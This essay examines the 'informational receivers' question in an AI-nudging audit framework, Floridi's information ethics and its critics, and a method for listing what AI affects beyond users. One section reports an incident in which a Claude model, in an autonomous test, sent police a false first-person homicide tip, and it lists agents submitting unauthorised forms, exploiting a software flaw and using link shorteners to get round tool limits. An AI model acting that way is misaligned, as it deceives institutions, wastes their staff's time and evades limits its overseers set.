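# Identifying what AI affects beyond its users: democracy, literacy and other informational receivers

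## What an informational receiver is and where the idea comes from

An AI system affects people other than its user, including parents, teachers and people who have never opened the product. Some ethicists hold that it also affects things that are not people, such as democratic institutions, a population's level of literacy, or shared reference works. An informational receiver is an institution, a shared practice, a body of knowledge or a condition of a population, considered as something an action can affect.

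The phrase "informational receivers" comes from *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (Ganapini and Panai, 2023), which contains twenty groups of questions for an independent auditor to ask social media and video game companies. Nudging means steering people's choices without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much, as when a form makes organ donation the default. In AI nudging, a system learns from each user's data and keeps adapting its prompts to that user. Criterion 11.2 is the question "Has the company identified other informational receivers of the moral action?" It is explained in a single sentence, which gives democracy and literacy level as examples, followed by "etc."

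In the underlying theory, everything is an informational receiver, including the children, and the word "other" reflects this. The question concerns what remains once the company has accounted for the people. For an audit, the narrower sense of the term, which covers only what is not a person, is more useful.

### The model behind the question

Ganapini and Panai describe a moral situation using seven elements. They took this scheme from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sets it out in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*. An example of such a situation is a recommendation system choosing videos for a fourteen-year-old girl.

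1. The agent produces the action. Here it is the recommender, which in practice is usually a collection of programs working together.
2. The receiver is whatever the action reaches: a person, a group or, more generally, any "information entity".
3. The action, or information process, is the run of suggestions that passes from agent to receiver. The nudges sit inside it.
4. Each party has a shell, meaning its own stock of information and its own picture of the world. The girl's shell includes her habits, her tastes and whatever she has learned to distrust.
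5. The factual information is what the agent has to go on about the situation. It can be wrong, since some young people give a false age when they sign up.
6. The situation itself is the stretch of space and time in which the action takes place, say an hour on a school night. Floridi calls it the envelope.
7. The infosphere is the whole environment: all the entities that exist, described as information, with their properties, processes and relations.

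Floridi borrows his sense of "information" from object-oriented programming, a way of writing software in which each unit combines data with rules for how the unit behaves. The term does not refer to news or data files here. His example is a chess pawn, which is defined by a set of facts (it is white, it stands on a certain square) and three rules about moving, capturing and promotion. If the piece goes missing, the players can put a cork on its square and keep playing.

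A democracy fits this description of an information object fairly well. It has a current state, including who holds office and who may vote, and rules that turn votes into a new state. Literacy level fits less well because it is a measurement of a population, closer to the pawn's whiteness than to the pawn. Floridi counts the attributes of objects as part of the infosphere, so an action can still affect literacy in his model. But the two examples in criterion 11.2 are different kinds of thing, and a method that suits one may not suit the other.

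The scheme dates from Floridi (1999), *Information ethics*, which described any action as a relation between an agent and a "patient", philosophers' usual word for whoever or whatever receives the action. Floridi complained that the main ethical traditions neglect the patient. Virtue ethics concentrates on the agent's character, while consequentialism and duty-based ethics concentrate on the action. Medical and environmental ethics start from the patient, and Floridi wanted to extend their approach from living things to everything. He laid out the seven elements, with diagrams of how they interact, in *Does Information Have a Moral Worth in Itself?* (1999). Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, described moral patients as "entities that can be acted upon for good or evil". The 2011 reprint defines the class more formally as every entity that can in principle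 qualify as a receiver of moral action.

Ganapini and Panai altered the scheme in two places. They replaced "patient" with "receiver" because, they say, people outside ethics generally misread "patient". Floridi had already used the term in 1999, when he wrote of ethical theories that put the "receiver" of an action at the centre and its "transmitter" at the edge.

Ganapini and Panai's other, deeper change is to give the receiver a shell, which Floridi gave only to the agent. They even use Floridi's phrase for the agent's shell, "info-frame encapsulation", in a heading about the receiver. This makes sense for children, because a nudge's effect on a child depends largely on how much she understands. But it creates a problem for criterion 11.2. Ganapini and Panai write that all agents and receivers, whether human, artificial or hybrid, have a personal representation of the world, and neither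 a democracy nor a literacy rate has one. Floridi's original version, in which the receiver has no shell, therefore suits informational receivers better than the version in the audit.

Floridi's account of how effects spread connects this model to democracy and literacy. He compares a message to a vector, which has a direction and a force, and contrasts it with a switch. Once the agent has sent the message, the agent soon loses control of its effects, which pass from object to object, usually weakening as they go. His example of an effect that travels well past its first target is a child who suffers abuse and later becomes an abuser. He writes that, in principle, all seven elements can be patients, including the infosphere.

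An auditor who accepts this has a reason to look beyond the user but no reason to stop at any particular point, because the list of everything an action eventually affects is endless. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi also holds that every entity has some minimal moral worth as information, but an auditor can use the model without accepting this.

### Users, the people around them, and everything else

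The direct users are the children and teenagers on the platform. Ganapini and Panai also write of "second-level receivers", and they want a company's ethics committee to include non-experts who represent them, to avoid paternalistic decisions and reveal hidden risks. They are inconsistent about who belongs in this group. They list parents, teachers, children and teenagers as stakeholders for the committee, which mixes users with the people around them, and elsewhere they name parents and second-level stakeholders side by side as if the two were different. A workable rule is to count anyone whom the action reaches through someone else's use as a second-level receiver.

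In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg explains how harming one person can also harm another. The second person may depend on the first for help, or may want the first person's well-being for its own sake, steadily enough to have a stake in it. On Feinberg's account, anyone who maims a child also harms the loving parent, but a stranger upset by seeing a hit-and-run victim is unhappy without being harmed. By that test, the mother of a girl who has stopped sleeping because of a video feed may have a complaint of her own, while a newspaper reader saddened by the story does not.

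Feinberg even allows that someone who corrupts a young child's character may harm only the parents. The child may grow up perfectly able to pursue his own interests, but his parents are harmed because they had a strong stake in his moral development. An assessment limited to direct users would miss this harm.

A company cannot consult an informational receiver, such as a literacy rate, by giving it a seat on the committee as it could a parent. Somebody has to measure the receiver or speak on its behalf, and Ganapini and Panai do not propose anyone to do this. One person can also fall into several categories. A teacher may use a platform in the evening, face pupils the next morning who are tired from doing the same, and be one of the citizens whose elections the platform influences. An assessor who records her only as a user will miss the other two effects.

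A single child's reading is also distinct from a population's literacy. Ganapini and Panai ask separately whether nudges wear down a child's own ability to make sense of things, an effect they call semantic decay.

### Affecting, harming and wronging

Calling democracy a receiver means only that an action affects it. People easily go from this to saying that the action harms or wrongs democracy, but each of those claims needs its own support.

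An action affects a thing when it leaves the thing different from what it would otherwise have been. The effect can be good or bad. A game that happens to teach spelling affects literacy, and Ganapini and Panai want companies to reinforce unintended good effects as well as reduce bad ones. Someone who says that a system affects literacy needs only evidence about cause and effect.

Feinberg uses a definition of harm that he calls orthodox among legal theorists: someone harms a person by invading (blocking or thwarting) one of that person's interests. A person has an interest in something if he stands to gain or lose depending on its condition. Wanting something is not enough to give him an interest in it, since many football fans long for their team to win without having any stake in the result. An earthquake can ruin people but does not harm them in this sense, because only human beings,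 singly or in organisations, can invade an interest. On this account, harm that comes through a recommender must be traced to the people or the company behind it. Because the definition is about persons, it lets one say that citizens suffer harm when a democracy in which they have a stake decays, but it leaves open whether the democracy itself does.

Wronging is narrower still. The philosopher Kenneth Himma writes in *There's something about Mary* that a thing has moral standing if and only if some moral agent has a duty about how to treat it and owes that duty to the thing itself. Even if his dog had no moral standing, he says, other people would still have a duty not to kick it, but they would owe that duty to him. He also thinks it is a category mistake to suppose that anyone could owe an obligation to pleasure, rather than to the person who feels it. The same doubt seems to apply to a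 literacy rate, which also describes a condition people are in, and less obviously to a parliament.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "patient". Floridi and Sanders count anything an agent can act upon for good or evil as a moral patient, so a literacy rate might qualify because an action can make it better or worse. For Himma, it qualifies only if somebody can wrong it. The word "receiver" has the advantage, which Ganapini and Panai do not mention, of not implying that anyone owes the receiver anything.

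An act can also be wrong when its harm is hard to find. Floridi considers a hacker who breaks into a system and defends himself by saying he made no use of what he saw. Floridi argues that this defence fails because the unauthorised access was itself the breach of privacy. An assessor who looked only for measurable damage would probably miss that breach.

For a company facing criterion 11.2, the dog example matters more than the hacker example. The company does not have to settle whether anyone can wrong a democracy before it looks for effects on one, because a duty about democracy, owed to its citizens, is reason enough to look.

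### What an auditor gets from the framework

Ganapini and Panai attach to each question the kind of evidence an auditor should see. For criterion 11.2, this is the company's ethical risk assessment, its chain of custody (a record of who has handled the material) and internal documents. Criterion 11.1 calls for a detailed study of who receives the action directly or indirectly. Criterion 17.1 concerns how many receivers an action can affect. Their reason is that a larger number makes subgroups with shared characteristics more likely to form, and a company should then monitor them more closely. The receivers counted here are people, as are those covered by the monitoring they ask for elsewhere (the whole user population, children, subgroups and outliers), and they ask for nothing comparable for democracy or literacy.

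A company could probably satisfy criterion 11.2 by copying the criterion's two examples into a risk assessment. For a company's record of ethical decisions, Ganapini and Panai tell the auditor to check that the record exists and that the justifications are sound procedurally, "not ethically". If an auditor treats 11.2 the same way, a copied answer will look much like a thoughtful one.

The rest of the document adds little to the idea. The dangers that Ganapini and Panai describe for social media and video games include lost sleep, addiction, sexual abuse, invasions of privacy, overspending and discrimination. All of these affect individual young people or minorities, and they present no evidence that nudging has damaged a democracy or lowered a literacy rate. They warn that many small actions by many agents can add up to systemic disruption, and they assign the effect on the infosphere to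 what they call oversight criteria. But the questions about governance, ethics committees, staff training and legal compliance don't cover that effect. Criterion 11.2, which appears under a heading about whether a product suits the receiver's age, is the only question in the audit that covers effects on anything other than people.

The framework has no measure of harm either. Its stated goal is that a system should keep the moral situation neutral, and Ganapini and Panai call anything likely to lead away from that goal an ethical risk. An assessor can guess what neutral would look like for one child's sleep, but for a democracy they would need a baseline describing how things would stand without the system, and the framework does not supply one.

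Ganapini and Panai acknowledge much of this. They present their work as groundwork for a full audit, with no definitive answers to its own criteria and no way to rate companies or their levels of risk. They concede that their definitions and their choice of the informational approach may look arbitrary. They also write that the framework "has not proven its value on the ground" and needs testing and validation before anyone can put it into operation. They provide the question and a place to record the answer, so anyone who wants to answer criterion 11.2 today has to assemble a procedure from ethics, measurement, law and auditing practice. That means listing the receivers, deciding in what sense each one counts, estimating the effect on it, and reaching a verdict that somebody else can check.

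## Drawing up the list of receivers for an AI system

An assessor can draw up the list in five steps.

1. Decide what counts as the system and what counts as its action.
2. Trace the routes outward. A route is the chain of steps by which the action reaches a receiver.
3. Collect further candidates from people and from published documents.
4. Test each candidate.
5. Merge entries that turn out to be the same thing under two names.

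This order and the five routes and three tests below are working proposals that no regulator or standards body has adopted. Tracing comes before collecting because someone who starts from a published list tends to find only what is on it. Two cases illustrate the steps. The first is an invented but ordinary case of a chatbot that students use for homework, and the second happened in Philadelphia in July 2026.

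### Deciding what the system and its action are

At 11:27 pm on 18 July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website. The site gathers tips about open homicide cases (CBS News, 2026). Although it had seen nobody, the model wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description", gave a location near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the developer's account, reports that the page did not describe a suspect and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

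The developer, Anthropic, was running an automated test in which Claude invented its own tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening an account, giving out personal data, buying anything or submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms.

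An assessor could describe the action here as one submission, one test or a whole testing programme, and each description produces a different list of receivers. The Philadelphia tip reached one police department, but the whole programme reached much further. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases the company found into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting data that required an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, none of which the department processed. An assessor who considered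 only the Philadelphia tip would have left visa processing off the list.

The definition should leave out the model's purpose. Anthropic thinks that Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, and it matters for blame, but the police received a first-person statement about a murder either way. The definition should include the people behind the system, because on Feinberg's account any harm would be the doing of Anthropic's staff, who chose the task and wrote the instructions.

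A usable definition for the homework chatbot might be, "A company offers a chatbot to secondary-school students in one country, who use it throughout their schooling to explain topics and to draft and correct written work." People are most likely to leave out the length of time, which matters because six years of drafting essays with the chatbot might affect a country's literacy, whereas one explanation of photosynthesis would not. The definition should also record whether the chatbot only talks or can act on other websites, because that determines whether one of the five routes applies.

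### Five routes outward

The most familiar way an AI system affects these receivers is by changing its users. A student who asks for a summary of every chapter may lose the habit of reading long texts, and as an adult she may struggle with a tenancy agreement. Enough students like her would lower the literacy of a population. The changes can also be good, since a boy with nobody at home to ask can get fractions explained at ten in the evening. AI can change users' beliefs as well as their skills. If a chatbot gives thousands of students the same wrong account of how their parliament works, they take it with them when they start to vote.

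Output left in shared records can do damage without changing the user. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a paragraph on the history of her town, gets one with an invented date, and pastes it into an online encyclopedia. A local journalist copies the date. Neither the journalist nor his readers have used the chatbot or know it was involved, and the student may have got a good mark for the paragraph. This route is distinct because its effect outlasts the conversation, sometimes by years. The false tip also took this route, because it stayed in the police department's records after the test was over.

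AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as producing text, can act directly on outside institutions. If an agent submits a form, for example, someone at the institution has to open it, check it and decide what to do with it. This takes up staff time and burdens the institution's procedures even if nobody comes to believe anything false. Agents can also do this by accident. Novaknown reports that in one test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but Claude submitted them several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow.

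People also give up activities because the AI replaces them. For example, older pupils at a school might run a homework room in the afternoons. If most of the younger pupils start asking a chatbot instead, attendance could fall until the room closes. Every user may be content with the exchange, but the pupils who never took to the chatbot also lose the room, as do the older pupils who learned by teaching. These losses are easy to miss because the company's logs don't record them. An assessor has to ask people what they did before they had the product, and who else depended on those activities.

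Changed expectations can affect people who have never encountered the system's output. Once everyone knows that AI can produce a convincing recording, a politician caught on a real one can call it fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Similarly, a teacher may doubt an essay that a student wrote herself. Because no chatbot wrote the essay, it is hard to assign the effect to any one company. A fair entry lists the company as one of many contributors and leaves the size of its share for later.

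An AI system can affect the same receiver by several routes. Students' literacy may suffer both because their habits change and because a reading group closes. The assessor should list literacy once, with both routes, because two entries would make one loss look like two.

### Where to look for more candidates

Tracing routes depends on the assessor's imagination, so it helps to check the result against what other people have noticed. A good place to start is value sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology that Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s. Designers who use it identify indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system but do not use it. With a hospital records system, for example, doctors and nurses are the users, and patients are indirect stakeholders. For the homework chatbot, designers would quickly identify teachers, parents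 and the pupils who do without it. Later writing on the method allows institutions and whole societies to be stakeholders. But the method relies heavily on interviews, surveys and imagined scenarios of use, which work best when there is somebody to ask, so a literacy rate tends to get onto the list only if a teacher or librarian raises it.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts from a wider range. NIST accepts that individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet can all suffer harm. The framework sorts harms into harm to people, to an organisation and to an ecosystem, with societal harm under people. Its examples of societal harm are damage to democratic participation and to educational access, which are close to the "democracy and literacy level" of the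 audit question. Educational access is not the same as literacy, though, because a country can have every child in school and still have many who read badly.

The NIST categories cover what AI may harm but not how the harm happens, so an assessor could copy "democratic participation" into a table without learning anything about the product. The categories may also change for reasons unrelated to AI's effects. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST is preparing a revised version. A chatbot can affect which false beliefs people hold whether or not the framework mentions misinformation. An assessor who uses the framework should record which version they used.

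Published taxonomies of harm go into more detail. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind produced one for language models in 2022. Renee Shelby and colleagues produced one for algorithmic systems in 2023, with a category for harms to social systems that includes political, civic and cultural harms. These taxonomies are useful reminders, but they sort kinds of harm rather than the things harmed, so literacy or democracy may appear under several headings or none. They also draw largely on earlier literature, so a taxonomy from 2022 has little about agents that fill in government forms. Because they list only harms, they leave out receivers that a product improves.

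Developers publish accounts of what their models should protect. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says Claude should avoid damaging the structures that support public discussion, collective decisions and self-government. It highlights two concerns, illegitimate concentrations of power and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models behave, rules out using those models to erode participation in civic processes.

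An auditor should take these candidates seriously, at least because the company has already accepted that they matter and would have little ground to object to their inclusion. But both documents are about how a model should behave, and Anthropic wrote its constitution with Claude as the main reader. A homework chatbot could follow both documents fully and still empty the homework room. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether a person would, on reflection, endorse relying on it, but Claude makes that judgement about one user at a time. The company also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. The Philadelphia tip is an example, since the constitution sets a high standard of honesty.

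Records of past incidents show what a system has reached, but a company finds only what it looks for, in the order it looks. According to Novaknown, Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and ending with the "lower-risk" ones, where it found the false tip on 28 September. Transcripts are good evidence of output left in records and of actions on outside institutions, but they provide almost no evidence of activities given up or expectations changed.

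The easiest source of entries for the list is often someone affected by the system. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the Philadelphia police as saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". Two entries in the finished table below come from that sentence.

### Three tests for keeping a candidate

A candidate stays on the list only if its condition can get better or worse, and somebody can say at least roughly what worse would look like. If students who use chatbots all start to write "delve", the English language has changed, but English changes all the time. Until someone explains why this change is a decline, "the English language" should stay off the list. "Society" fails because it can get worse in so many ways that nobody could tell which one the entry meant. The usual remedy is to replace the entry with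 a narrower one, such as whether first-time voters know how their parliament is elected.

The assessor must also be able to state the route from the product to the candidate step by step, and each step must be checkable in principle. For the homework room, the steps are that students ask the chatbot, fewer come to the room, and the school closes it. The assessor could check the second step against attendance figures. The claim that "the chatbot weakens critical thinking, which undermines democracy" leaves out the steps between one student's habits and a form of government, so the assessor should supply them or drop the entry. The test mostly removes candidates that sound serious but have no connection to the product. It is deliberately easy to pass, because a stated route is only a hypothesis and the assessor estimates the size of the effect later.

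Finally, the candidate must not repeat another entry under a different name. One can check by asking whether either could get worse while the other stayed the same. "Reading ability among school-leavers" could hardly decline without "the literacy of young adults" declining too, so they are one entry. The reliability of homework grades and teachers' trust in homework are two entries, because grades could become useless as evidence while teachers went on believing them, or teachers could become suspicious of grades that were still sound. A school would want to know which of these problems it had.

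An AI system can affect one receiver through another. For example, if it weakens literacy, people may find it harder to follow an election, which can harm democracy. The assessor can keep both receivers on the list but should record the link, so that nobody later adds the two harms together as if they were independent.

### How lists go wrong

Lists of receivers tend to grow. Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT published the AI Risk Repository in 2024 with 777 risks gathered from 43 earlier taxonomies and frameworks, and an assessor who tried to consider them all would never reach a verdict on any. Floridi's model gives no stopping point either, but the three tests do. The rejected candidates are worth keeping on a separate page, with the reason for each, so that a reviewer who disagrees or has new evidence can put one back.

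Some lists treat an abstraction as a person. Phrases such as "democracy suffers" and "truth is betrayed" suggest someone with feelings, so a reader may accept that a wrong has occurred without asking who lost what. Whether democracy counts morally for its own sake is an open question that needs an argument. The assessor can avoid the problem by naming a condition. For example, "democracy" could become "whether voters can find out where and when to vote". If no such condition comes to mind, the candidate receiver has probably already failed the first test.

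Counting one harm twice is harder to spot because the duplicates may look quite different. A list for the homework chatbot might contain weaker essays, falling literacy and a less capable workforce. Much of that could be a single loss, seen in the classroom, in national statistics and by employers. The check from the third test helps here too. If the workforce could only become less capable because its members wrote worse, that harm belongs in a note on the literacy entry.

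In practice, the most likely mistake is to list things that could embarrass the company. NIST's category of harm to an organisation includes harm to its reputation, and a business has good reason to track that, but in a separate register. A company can find the misplaced entries by asking whether each would stay on the list if nobody outside the company ever found out. By Novaknown's count, the false tip was in the police records for 81 days before the police heard of it. For almost all of that time, Anthropic's reputation was unaffected, so a list based on reputation would have been empty.

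### The homework chatbot

Under the definition given earlier, the chatbot talks but does not act on other websites, so it cannot affect receivers by acting on outside institutions. If the company later adds an agent that logs in to a school's website and hands in the work, the assessor will have to reopen the list.

| Receiver | Kind | Route | What better or worse would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who use it | Direct users | Changed users | What each can read, write and work out unaided |
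| Teachers and parents | Second-level receivers | Changed users; changed expectations | Time spent on marking and disputes; how well they can tell what a child has learned |
| Students who do not use it | Second-level receivers | Activities given up; changed expectations | Whether they can still get help, and whether teachers believe their work is their own |
| Literacy of the country's school-leavers | Informational | Changed users; activities given up | The share who can understand an unfamiliar text and write about it without help |
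| First-time voters' knowledge of how government works | Informational | Changed users | How accurately they answer basic questions about it |
| Homework grades as evidence of ability | Informational | Output left in shared records | How closely the grades match results in supervised exams |
| Teachers' trust in unsupervised work | Informational | Changed expectations | How often they doubt honest work, and how often they accept work that is not the student's own |
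| Homework rooms and study groups | Informational | Activities given up | Whether they still run, and for whom |
| Public reference pages that students edit | Informational | Output left in shared records | The share of added claims that a source supports |

Several candidates were left off the list. "The education system" was a loose name for the grades, the teachers' trust and the study groups taken together. "Democracy" was replaced by the entry on first-time voters, whom the chatbot can affect by a simple route: students ask it for help with civics homework and remember what it tells them. "Critical thinking" was harder to decide. A student can read fluently and still believe anything she reads, so critical thinking could in principle get worse while literacy held steady. It will stay on the page of rejected candidates until someone proposes a way to measure it separately. The company's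 standing with schools was moved to the business register.

The rows for people and the rows for institutions overlap. When a homework room closes, pupils lose something, and it is not obvious that there is any loss beyond theirs. Both rows should stay at this stage, but nobody should add them together before deciding whether the harm is to the pupils alone.

AI could easily improve several of the receivers in the table. A chatbot that corrects a weak writer's drafts might raise literacy, and the table lists that effect in the same row as a decline in literacy.

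### The false police tip

The action here is the single submission of 18 July. No member of the public was using the system. Anthropic, which was running the test, was the nearest thing to a direct user. Everyone and everything else the tip could affect was outside the company.

The police told ABC News that the tip went to spam, without explaining why, and that nobody forwarded it to homicide investigators. They learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them, though Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. Officers then searched the tip records and found it. The last column separates what happened from what could have happened, because a near miss and an injury should be judged differently.

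| Receiver | Kind | Route | What better or worse would mean | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's family | Second-level receivers | Action on an outside institution | Whether a false lead delays the case or raises hopes | Nobody followed up the tip |
| Investigators | Second-level receivers | Action on an outside institution | Hours spent on false leads | They never received it; officers spent some time in October finding it |
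| People living near the street in the tip | Second-level receivers | Action on an outside institution | Whether they come under suspicion | No sign of any effect |
| The department's tip records | Informational | Output left in shared records | The share of entries from people with something to report | One false entry, unknown to the police for 81 days |
| The tip line as a way of reaching detectives | Informational | Action on an outside institution | How quickly and reliably a true tip gets through | No sign of delay |
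| Trust in anonymous online tips | Informational | Changed expectations | Whether the police read them with an open mind, and whether witnesses still send them | Unknown |

The tip records and the tip line are similar but distinct. In this case, the records contained a false statement while the line, as far as anyone knows, worked normally. "Justice" and "the rule of law" are not in the table because every route anyone can state to either passes through an entry already there. No candidate came from activities given up, and an assessor should leave a route empty if it yields nothing.

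The entry on trust is the least certain, and it could matter more than the tip itself. A frightened witness might also leave the contact fields blank, so if police departments respond to cases like this one by filtering anonymous submissions more strictly, some true tips will go to spam with the false ones. The family's entry is also less certain than it looks. The police have not disclosed which murder the tip concerned, so any family with a case on the site might wonder whether it was theirs. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal, and the evidence supports that for the rows where the outcome is known.

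## Deciding whether information itself has moral worth

The homework room's row in the table records a loss beyond the pupils' own only if homework rooms, literacy or democracy matter morally for their own sake. The most ambitious argument that they do is Floridi's information ethics, in which everything that exists has at least a little moral worth.

### The argument for including everything

The argument runs through several of Floridi's papers and has four steps.

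1. It is possible to describe anything that exists as an information object, like the chess pawn.
2. Ethics has widened its circle over time, from persons to animals and then to all life.
3. Nobody has a good reason to stop the widening anywhere short of existence itself.
4. So everything that exists has some moral worth of its own, though it may be very small and other considerations can override it.

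The argument depends mostly on its third step. Floridi defends it with the case of Mary, a baby whose brain is dead from birth and who will never think or choose. Immanuel Kant held that only free and rational beings have moral worth in themselves, which seems to imply that a surgeon could take Mary's organs without moral justification. A Kantian might answer that Mary could have been rational. Floridi replies that if this only means that her being rational involves no contradiction, the same is true of a chicken. He adds that if it means she would have been rational had things gone normally, it explains why she would have deserved respect, but not why she deserves any now.

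Floridi's own explanation is that people respect Mary for something she shares with a much wider class of things. That cannot be only life, because a corpse deserves some respect too. In the *Iliad*, for example, Apollo condemns Achilles for abusing Hector's body. Floridi concludes that the shared property is her nature as an information object. He adds that people already respect some lifeless things. Geologists, for instance, have a code of conduct against painting bright numbers on rock faces.

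A second argument bears more directly on democracy. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor held that living things deserve respect because each has a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Floridi points out that a company, a political party or a form of government would also pass this test. He then loosens the test by replacing benefit and harm with enhancement and damage, so that statues and databases pass too. The first step is easier to accept than the second, because people argue sensibly about whether a democracy is flourishing, but it is hard to see what flourishing would be for a database.

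Floridi tests the idea by imagining two worlds that are alike except that one has lost a unique database. Nobody is better or worse off as a result. He thinks the world that still has the database is very slightly better, simply because there is more in it. He calls the idea that deleting an old copy of a database is a crime "just too silly".

### Entropy and the four principles

In physics, entropy is a measurable quantity, often explained as disorder. Floridi uses the word for the destruction, pollution or depletion of information objects, where depletion means a marked loss of quantity, content, quality or value. Burning the only copy of a parish register causes entropy in his sense because it destroys the record, regardless of how much heat the fire produces.

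He builds four principles on this idea:

1. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
2. Prevent it.
3. Remove it.
4. Protect, extend, improve and enrich the infosphere.

The chatbot's company broke the first principle when the invented date reached an online encyclopedia. It would have followed the second by checking such output beforehand, and an editor who corrects the page follows the third. Following the fourth means doing more than repair, such as paying for new entries on towns that have none.

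The principles are harder to apply when their aims conflict. The fourth principle, in the 1999 version, is to increase the quantity, quality and variety of information. A company that uses AI to publish a million thin articles may increase the quantity while lowering the average quality, and the principles include no rule for weighing one against the other. The definition of entropy also includes loss of value, so anyone who uses it must first decide what is valuable.

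### Whether the argument works

Himma finds the arguments insufficient and the conclusion implausible. He starts with the second step, arguing that even if philosophers have widened the moral circle, that does not show that they were right to, or that anyone should widen it further. Many people still reject the earlier stages, including those who see nothing wrong with eating factory-farmed animals.

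Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*, replies to the same objection from another critic. He says that he never offered the trend as an argument, only as an explanation of why the question comes up now. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier paper, which calls it "the historical argument" and counts it as further support. If he gives up that argument, only the third step is left to support the conclusion.

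Himma also doubts that the case of Mary supports that step. A corpse and a rock are equally information objects, so this shared nature cannot explain why people treat a corpse with more respect. Floridi allows that life and reason add worth, but then those features explain the difference, and someone who rejects information ethics can appeal to them too. Himma believes that Mary's body deserves respect, but he would give up that belief if it entailed a duty to respect nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage.

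His most technical objection concerns what an information object is. He takes it to be a set of true statements describing a thing. Such a set is abstract, like the number two, so nobody can damage it. If a disk burns, people lose access to what was on it, but the set of statements is unaffected. On this reading, nobody could break the first principle. Floridi says in his later replies that he means the things themselves, understood as patterns of information. The principle can then be broken, since fire can destroy a disk, but this doesn't explain why being a pattern of information should give the disk any moral worth.

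Floridi's main answer is to shift the burden of proof. In *Understanding Information Ethics* (2009), he proposes treating everything as worthy of respect until "proven guilty", and the 2010 paper compares this with the presumption of innocence in court. He argues that people will have behaved better if the presumption is correct, and will have done nothing wrong by showing too much respect if it is mistaken.

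This argument is weaker than it looks. Courts presume innocence because a wrongful conviction wrongs the defendant. Everyone agrees that a defendant can be wronged, but whether a database can be is the question at issue. Extra respect for information is also harmless only if it doesn't use resources that people need. If a company preserves an unread archive with money that would have paid for moderators to protect children, those children are less safe. Floridi would put the children's interests first in that case. But if the archive's worth is overridden whenever a person would lose by it, it can decide only cases in which no person has anything at stake.

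### Whether things matter only because of people

Some critics accept that things deserve respect but say this is because those things matter to people. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, agrees with Floridi that the moral circle should include more than human beings, and even some lifeless objects. But he denies that an object must have worth of its own to deserve respect. Just as people learn to respect a neighbour's property for the neighbour's sake, they can respect a great painting or a rock formation because it matters to others, including people not yet born. Brey adds that even if animals, rocks and paintings each had worth of their own, they might have it for different reasons, so it would not follow that everything else has it too.

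Brey also objects that information ethics gives everything equal worth. If being an information object is what counts, a work of Shakespeare counts no more than pulp fiction, and a human being no more than a vat of toxic waste. In a 2009 paper answering a different critic, Floridi rejects this inference. All physical objects take up space, he says, but they are not all the same size. Likewise, everything can have some worth without having equal worth. This answers the charge of equality, but the theory then needs a way to tell more worth from less.

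Doyle (2010), in *A Critique of Information Ethics*, argues that Floridi has not shown why the moral community should extend beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. On that view, what happens to a democracy matters because of how it affects its citizens and anyone else. Floridi replies that pain and pleasure are only signals of what helps or threatens a creature's existence, so caring only about them is like worrying about a dishwasher's warning light and ignoring the lack of salt.

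But pain is bad for whoever feels it, even when it signals nothing. The reply also leaves out preferences, the second half of Doyle's boundary. A citizen may want a vote even if losing it would never cause her pain, and a view that counts preferences can count hers. Floridi complains that an ethics of pain and pleasure must disregard future generations and governments. But future people will suffer and have preferences, so Doyle's boundary can include much of what an assessor of democracy or literacy would want to protect.

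In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, Capurro (2008) argues that things have no value until someone values them, and that value arises from the way people live together and use things. People are different because they do the valuing, which gives them a dignity that no price can express. Floridi replied that valuing something may mean recognising a value that is already there, and asked whether a person whom nobody valued would have none. That is a good question about persons, but Capurro already treats them as a special case, so it does little to show that databases have value of their own.

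Capurro also objects to Floridi's metaphysics, his account of what reality ultimately consists of. He thinks Floridi mistakes one way of interpreting the world for the truth about it. Part of his criticism wrongly assumed that the infosphere was a realm separate from ordinary life, and he withdrew that part when Floridi explained that the term means the whole of reality. He still maintained that the theory was a form of Platonism, a view that treats abstract forms as the basis of everything.

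Brey illustrates the difficulty with tree rings, which reveal a tree's age only to somebody who has the concepts of a tree, a ring and a year. If information depends in this way on who receives it, it cannot give a tree any worth that is independent of everyone. Floridi's answer is that reality fundamentally consists of differences that exist whether or not anyone notices them. Brey accepts that this could be true but finds no compelling argument for it. We can see that voters have a complaint against a company that damages an election without knowing what reality consists of.

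### A store of disinformation

Suppose that a week before an election, a web-hosting company finds 40,000 invented news stories on one of its servers. Many give the wrong polling day. Deleting the stories would destroy 40,000 information objects and would probably help voters.

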